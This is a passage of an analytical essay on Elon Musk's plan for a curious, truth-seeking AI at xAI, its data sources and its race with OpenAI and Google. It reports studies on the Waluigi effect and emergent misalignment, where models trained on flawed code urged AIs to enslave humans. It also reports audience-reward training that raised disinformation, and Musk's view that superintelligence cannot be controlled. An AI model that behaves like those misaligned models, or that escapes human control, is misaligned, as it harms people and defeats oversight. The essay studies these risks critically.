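Musk named Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in abundance alongside vastly more intelligent machines, as the closest thing to a good future. Mowshowitz considers even the Culture rather dystopian, because most human lives in it make no difference to anything. Musk seems unusually comfortable with the idea that people would survive because they are interesting. He told Patel that if our world is a simulation, whoever runs it probably shuts down boring simulations. But wars are interesting too, so an AI that keeps people around for that reason might not protect them from war.

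### Whose morality?

A simpler approach would be to train an AI to treat people well, but Musk objected, in remarks that Alexander quotes, that "if you try to program morality, you have to ask whose morality". Alexander has some sympathy with this, because he finds it creepy to build one culture's values into an AI and worries that doing so could end moral progress. People once accepted slavery, and an AI with their values might have preserved it.

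But Musk's plan faces the same question, because someone has to decide that an AI should value curiosity above kindness, and Musk has done so. Alexander thinks Musk is still choosing the AI's goal, only in "a roundabout way which he can't take back". Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it started vivisecting people. This leaves open who gives the orders. Alexander hopes that many people will have AIs with different aims and that governments will keep order among them, which is close to what Musk believed when he helped found OpenAI.

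### The Waluigi effect

Musk also has a technical objection to programming morality. Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) proposes that training a language model to have a desirable trait makes it easier to draw out the opposite one. The name comes from Nintendo's *Super Mario* games, in which Waluigi is the unpleasant opposite of the hero Luigi. Nardo offers three explanations. Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them. Once a character has been described in detail, specifying its opposite takes very little extra information. And stories pair heroes with villains, so a model that has learned from stories predicts that a villain will appear.

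At the launch talk Musk said that truth escapes this problem because physics has no opposite (Readwise). But a model that knows the facts of physics can still deny them, so its attitude to the facts has an opposite even if the facts themselves may not. Alexander argues that, if the theory is right, a curious AI would have an incurious counterpart that preferred moon rocks to people and therefore sterilised the Earth.

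In 2023 Alexander also doubted that the effect was common. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and he had never seen that training backfire and make it a Nazi. When he asked it to praise other historical figures and then Hitler, it refused to praise Hitler.

An experiment released in February 2025 further supported Musk's worry. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an unmentioned security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, against 0% for the original model. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The misaligned answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, a suggestion that someone tired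 of her husband hire a hitman, and praise for Nazi ideology. The researchers call this spread of misaligned behavior beyond the training task emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the character of an assistant that would give a user bad code without saying so, and to have behaved like that assistant in other contexts.

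This supports part of what Musk said. Good and bad traits are linked inside a model, and narrow training can reverse many of them at once. But he needed evidence that teaching a model to be good makes it easier to turn bad, and these models turned bad after training on bad examples. Betley and colleagues found the effect even in a base model, which had never been trained to be a helpful and harmless chatbot. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) also reports it in models without safety training, where it was stronger than in safety-trained ones. If moral training created the evil twin, the effect should have been weaker in the models without it.

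The twin more likely comes from the text that models learn from first. Wang and colleagues traced much of the effect to a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside the model, and reversed the misalignment with a little training on harmless data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four other models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting features brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination, which a truth-seeking AI trained on the same documents would also learn from.

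The nearest thing to a proof of Musk's claim is a theorem by Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat a language model as a blend of personas, each of which assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The blend raises each persona's probabilities to the power of that persona's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales them to add up to one. The weights also add up to one. If training gives more weight to a persona called Luigi while keeping the model's overall behaviour nearly the same, then either personas similar to Luigi must lose weight or personas opposed to him must gain it.

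For example, suppose Luigi gains 0.10 in weight, which by itself would shift the model's behaviour by 0.10 on the theorem's scale. If training allows a shift of only 0.02 and no persona similar to Luigi loses weight, an exact opposite of Luigi must gain at least 0.08, ignoring small approximation errors. If training allows a shift of 0.10 or more, the theorem doesn't require Waluigi to gain any weight.

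Developers do limit how far training changes a model, to protect its other abilities, but they teach it morals because they want it to behave differently. Lee and colleagues also caution that their personas need not match anything identifiable inside a real model. Luigi could equally be a curious or truthful persona, so the theorem is no reason to prefer Musk's plan to moral training. It even suggests that developers could improve moral training by deliberately drawing Waluigi out and then suppressing him.

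### Isaacson's comparison

Isaacson raises none of these objections. He ends his excerpt by likening the plan to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic novel about a supercomputer that must find the answer to life, the universe and everything. Isaacson says the book pulled Musk out of an existential depression in adolescence, and wonders whether it was "perhaps too formative". The comparison helps explain why the plan appeals to Musk. His team shared his taste for Adams, and at the launch talk Ross Nordeen spoke of asking the right questions in "the Douglas Adams mindset" (Readwise).

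Isaacson's account doesn't test whether such an AI would protect anyone, and the novel, The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy, is not encouraging. In it, a computer works out that the answer to the ultimate question is 42, which is useless because nobody knows the question. The beings who want the question build a second computer, the Earth, with people as part of it. After the Earth is destroyed, they become very interested in a surviving human, Arthur Dent, because he may have the question in his head, and they offer to buy his brain so that they can dice it.

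### Who would be in control

Mistakes in an AI's goals would matter less if people could correct them later, but Musk doesn't expect that they could. If there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological intelligence, he told Patel, it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control". He thought AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years. In 2023, when Isaacson asked him at the launch talk about AI in the physical world, Musk insisted that Tesla's Optimus robots needed a built-in off switch that no update could override (Readwise). That is a sensible precaution for a robot, but by his 2026 account people couldn't count on an off switch for a superintelligence.

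Musk's hopes for humanity had become more modest too. He had argued to Page that human consciousness was precious and must not be lost. In 2026 he still called himself "very pro-human", but he told Patel that the survival of intelligence would be a good thing, "ideally" including human intelligence, and that he wanted people to be "along for the ride". Mowshowitz credits him with admitting that people would lose control, but concludes that Musk, though pro-human in theory, is preparing for a non-human future.

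Mowshowitz also quotes a reply from Rob Bensinger, who argues that our survival need not depend on an AI finding us worth keeping, because governments could agree to ban the development of superintelligence. Musk had said in 2023 that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic (Alexander). Bensinger concedes that a ban won't happen by default, but thinks it is the best option and that political pressure could make it more likely.

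If people can't control a superintelligence, and the case that it would treat them well has this many gaps, the natural conclusion is that no one should build one. Musk answered at the launch talk that AGI was going to happen anyway, and that he could either watch or take part (Readwise). That is a reason to compete with OpenAI and Google, but not a reason to think a curious AI would be safe.

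## The data and the decision to compete with OpenAI and Google

Musk was starting years behind OpenAI and Google, and Isaacson writes that he had data they couldn't easily get. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and Google and Microsoft could draw on their search engines, cloud services and access to emails. According to Isaacson, Musk had more than a trillion tweets, with 500 million added each day, and 160 billion frames of video a day from the cameras on Tesla's cars.

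### Tweets and Tesla video

The two tweet figures are consistent. At 500 million a day, a trillion tweets would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Twitter had been running for about seventeen years by 2023, so an average of 160 million a day would have been enough to reach a trillion.

Tweets are short, however. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used a sample of a million public posts. About half were under 30 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and only about 1% were over 100. At 30 tokens each, a trillion tweets would come to roughly 30 trillion tokens, about twice what Meta used to train its Llama 3 models, though that total would include spam and repetition.

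The Tesla figure is harder to interpret. If a camera records 30 frames a second, 160 billion frames is about 1.5 million hours of footage, or about 185,000 hours of driving for cars with eight cameras each. But frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a system could learn far less from them than the count suggests. Isaacson also thought the video would help to train robots, because it shows people moving through real situations. It was of little use for a chatbot, which is what xAI built first.

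Musk told Isaacson that Twitter's data was "a side benefit" that he noticed only after the purchase. His account is probably true, since it makes him look less far-sighted than he might have liked.

### Closing the feed to rivals

Twitter had let other companies use its posts on fairly loose terms. In January 2023 Musk held a series of late-night meetings with his engineers to work out how to charge for this access. According to Isaacson, Musk saw a chance to make money and wanted to keep Google and Microsoft from using the posts to improve their chatbots. In July he temporarily limited how many tweets a person could view in a day. He was trying to stop the two companies from "scraping" tweets, or copying them automatically in bulk, but the limits also applied to ordinary readers and caused an uproar.

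xAI went public the same month. In his launch talk on 14 July, Musk said it would train its models on public tweets, and he accused all AI companies of having used Twitter's data illegally, as Dang and Hu (2023), in *Elon Musk says xAI will examine universe, work with Twitter and Tesla*, reported. His complaint was that rivals had taken the posts without Twitter's permission. It left open whether the people who wrote them should have a say.

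In July 2024 X changed its policy to let it train Grok on public posts. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead privacy regulator for X in the European Union, took the company to court. The regulator ended the case weeks later because X agreed to permanently limit its use of EU users' data, according to Engadget's *Ireland's privacy regulator is investigating X's use of public data*. The campaign group Noyb thought the regulator was being too soft and filed complaints in nine EU countries.

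On 28 March 2025, xAI bought X in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what an outsider would have paid for the posts. heise's *Suspected GDPR violations* describes the merger as partly a way to simplify the legal side of training Grok on user data. That may have been a motive, but EU privacy law applied to those users' data whoever owned the company.

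Two weeks later, on 11 April, the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used personal data in Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The fine could be up to 4% of global revenue, according to Reuters' *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data* (2025). As of early December 2026, the commission does not appear to have announced a decision.

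In November 2026 the commission also asked X to stop training models on a newer source of data, information about other people gathered by Grok Bot, X's AI agent. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relays a POLITICO report. On 4 December the commission said that several companies, which it didn't name, had promised not to train AI on private communications (Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026)). The statement doesn't mention public posts.

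### What tweets do to a model

Isaacson calls the tweets the world's most timely record of real conversation. The experiment by Xing and colleagues suggests that whether tweets improve a model depends heavily on which ones a developer uses.

The researchers took four small open models and trained them further on posts from X, which they sorted in two ways. The first was by engagement. They counted a post as junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, and compared these with posts that had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Each set held about 1.2 million tokens. The second was by content. They used GPT-4o-mini to separate sensational or superficial posts from high-quality ones, and its labels matched human annotators' 76% of the time. After the extra training, every model got the same brief training in following instructions.

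The table shows the scores of Llama 3 8B, the model they studied most closely, after training on only one kind of post. Higher is better except in the last row.

| Test | No posts | Long, ignored posts | Short, popular posts | High-quality posts | Low-quality posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Retrieval from long texts, overall | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
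| Finding the commonest words in a long text | 91.8 | 83.7 | 52.3 | 96.8 | 68.2 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

Short, popular posts did the most damage. When Xing and colleagues separated the two properties, popularity alone lowered scores on the science questions by 16.6 points, and shortness alone lowered them by 10. This is awkward for the owner of X. The site's recommendation system promotes posts that attract engagement, so the tweets users see most are the ones xAI has most reason to filter out.

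In 84% of its failures on the science questions, the damaged model gave an answer without reasoning first. Further training repaired only part of the harm. After ten times as many instruction examples, the model still scored 17.3 points below its original level on those questions.

A trillion tweets could still be useful for training. Both groups of posts came from X, and the high-quality ones left reasoning almost unchanged. Mixing in high-quality posts also helped a great deal, and the science score recovered to 77.6 when they made up just a fifth of the training text. xAI trains Grok on many other kinds of text, and its models are far larger than the ones tested, so any loss would presumably be much smaller.

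But the good posts didn't improve the model much either, and every kind of post made it more willing to follow harmful instructions. The experiment is a good argument for filtering the archive, but its tests didn't measure knowledge of current events or of how people talk, which is where Isaacson expected tweets to help.

### Learning from an audience

Isaacson saw a second use for Twitter, as a place to test how real people reacted to a chatbot's answers. Their reactions can reveal that an answer is confusing or wrong. But rewarding a model for favourable reactions is dangerous, because people sometimes prefer a false answer.

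El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured the effects of such rewards. The title refers to a Scott Alexander essay about competition that makes everyone sacrifice things they value. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people, who compared two versions of each message, explained their thoughts and picked a favourite. El and Zou then trained the models on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In one variant, they also trained the models to predict the audience's thoughts. Another AI model checked the results for harmful content.

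With the comments included, Qwen's social media posts beat those of its untrained version about 57.5% of the time. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In one case, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80.

El and Zou report this rise as 188.6%, which is correct but makes a small absolute change sound enormous. It also applies to only one model. Llama's posts became more popular too, yet their disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Still, across the two models and five kinds of harm, nine of ten comparisons showed an increase. In campaign statements, for example, disinformation rose from 5.70% to 7.23% for Qwen and from 5.08% to 6.41% for Llama. These increases occurred even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful.

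The researchers tested real people only on sales pitches, where participants chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). So training on a simulated audience can produce text that humans like, but the researchers didn't check whether real social media users would reward disinformation.

Isaacson doesn't say that xAI planned to reward Grok for popularity. Developers could also use reactions more carefully, such as by rewarding answers that hold up when experts try to correct them. Still, Musk wants his AI to be judged against reality, and audience reactions are a different standard. xAI blamed Grok's "MechaHitler" episode partly on a tendency to echo users.

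### The case for a third competitor

Data might help Musk compete, but he still had to explain why someone afraid of AI should build more of it. He said that AGI was coming anyway, and Dang and Hu reported that he used the launch talk to offer xAI's "good AGI" as an alternative to Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Isaacson describes the field in 2023 as a contest between two alliances, OpenAI with Microsoft and DeepMind with Google, and xAI would be a third option. *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023) reports that Kyle Kosic, who had come to xAI from OpenAI, thought the biggest danger was "monopolization by a couple of entities".

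Musk's decision to compete with OpenAI and Google rests on the idea on which he and Altman had founded OpenAI, that competing AI systems will keep one another in check. xAI also moved towards OpenAI's original openness in March 2024, when it released its first model, Grok-1, as open source.

However, a third option already existed. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, released its chatbot Claude in March 2023, the month Musk incorporated xAI. Competition also protects people only if at least some competitors are on their side. By 2026 Musk was saying that nobody would be able to control a superintelligence. Several uncontrollable systems might restrain one another without helping humans.

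The main objection to founding xAI is that a new competitor speeds up the race. Suppose a company wants to hold back a model for six months of safety testing, and each rival independently has a 10% chance of overtaking it in that time. The chance that at least one does is 19% with two rivals and 27% with three. These numbers are invented, but each additional rival does make waiting riskier. This also weakens the argument that AI is coming anyway, because each person who acts on that argument makes AI's arrival more likely.

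If xAI became strong enough to restrain OpenAI and Google, it would also be strong enough to make them rush. If it stayed far behind, it may not hurry them much, but it couldn't do much to restrain them either. Musk's argument requires the restraint to do more good than the rushing does harm, and he has never really shown that it would.

### Musk on slowing down

Musk has repeatedly supported restraint while competing. In July 2023, a few months after signing the pause letter, he said he had pushed for meetings with White House officials and had urged the Chinese government to regulate AI.

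Musk sounded quite different in August 2026, when he first addressed the staff of Cursor, an AI coding software company that SpaceX had just bought. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relays an account that The Information got from five anonymous insiders. Musk reportedly said that AI was sure to become too advanced for humanity to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did.

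Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it would matter who built an AI first if nobody could control it. It could matter because the first developers would choose the AI's goals for everyone, if the AI kept those goals after they lost control of it. The reports don't attribute this argument to Musk.

This makes the argument coherent, but everything would then depend on Musk giving the AI the right goals at the first attempt, and his case for being able to do that is weak. It also removes the hope that rival systems would check one another, because the point of getting there first is that nobody else can interfere.

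On 29 September 2026 Musk was one of six technology leaders who signed a White House accord on AI. *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (Constantin, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary pledge to set up internal controls and outside audits. That is not the same as agreeing to slow down, but Axios reported that Musk had also backed a call for a slowdown that month by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

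Musk was still behind his competitors in 2026, so a general slowdown would have helped him, just as the 2023 pause would have. His support for a slowdown would be more convincing if he had been leading when he gave it.

### How the forecast turned out

In 2023 Musk believed that Tesla's cars and robots gave him the lead in the race to AGI, despite OpenAI's better chatbots. He asked Isaacson who would win if Tesla had to make chatbots and OpenAI had to make self-driving cars, and answered, "We do."

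OpenAI never took up its half of the challenge, while Musk took up his through xAI and did not win. He was also willing to favour xAI over Tesla. In December 2023 he had Nvidia send X 12,000 processors that Tesla had been due to receive, and Tesla got X's later orders in exchange. In February 2025 xAI and other investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, which turned them down. Musk had other reasons to want OpenAI, including his lawsuit against it, but the bid suggests he was not already ahead.

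In April 2026, Musk testified in that lawsuit that xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it learns to imitate them. He added that AI companies generally do this to one another, which may be true. But xAI still found its rival's models worth learning from when it already had the tweets, so the tweets alone weren't enough.

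Distillation also fits badly with Musk's complaints about ChatGPT's politics, because a model trained to imitate another's answers can pick up its biases. The testimony doesn't establish that this happened to Grok, but it may be one reason the first version's politics resembled ChatGPT's.

By March 2026 Musk was admitting that he hadn't built xAI properly the first time and was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". According to Pearl, Bloomberg reported that xAI employees often wrote code with Claude instead of Grok. SpaceX had bought xAI in February at a valuation of $250 billion, and in August, to catch up, it bought Cursor for $60 billion in shares. Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing. The purchase meant newly depending on OpenAI, which supplied models to Cursor. OpenAI said in August that it would stop supplying them, citing contract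 violations by Musk's companies, but reversed the decision on 2 December.

International Business Times UK reported that on 10 November 2026, six weeks after he signed the White House accord, Musk said the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. He could still be right, and robots may yet make Tesla's video valuable. But the lead he claimed in 2023 did not carry over to language models, where most of the competition has taken place.

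Investors have still valued the business highly. xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. When SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, it estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion, 93% of it in AI.

xAI has been more successful at building data centres. Anthropic rents computing capacity at Colossus, its huge cluster in Memphis, and Google agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for capacity at xAI's sites. Musk had wanted to counter Google's power over AI since before he helped found OpenAI. He now sells computing power to Google and Anthropic, which helps both of them move faster.
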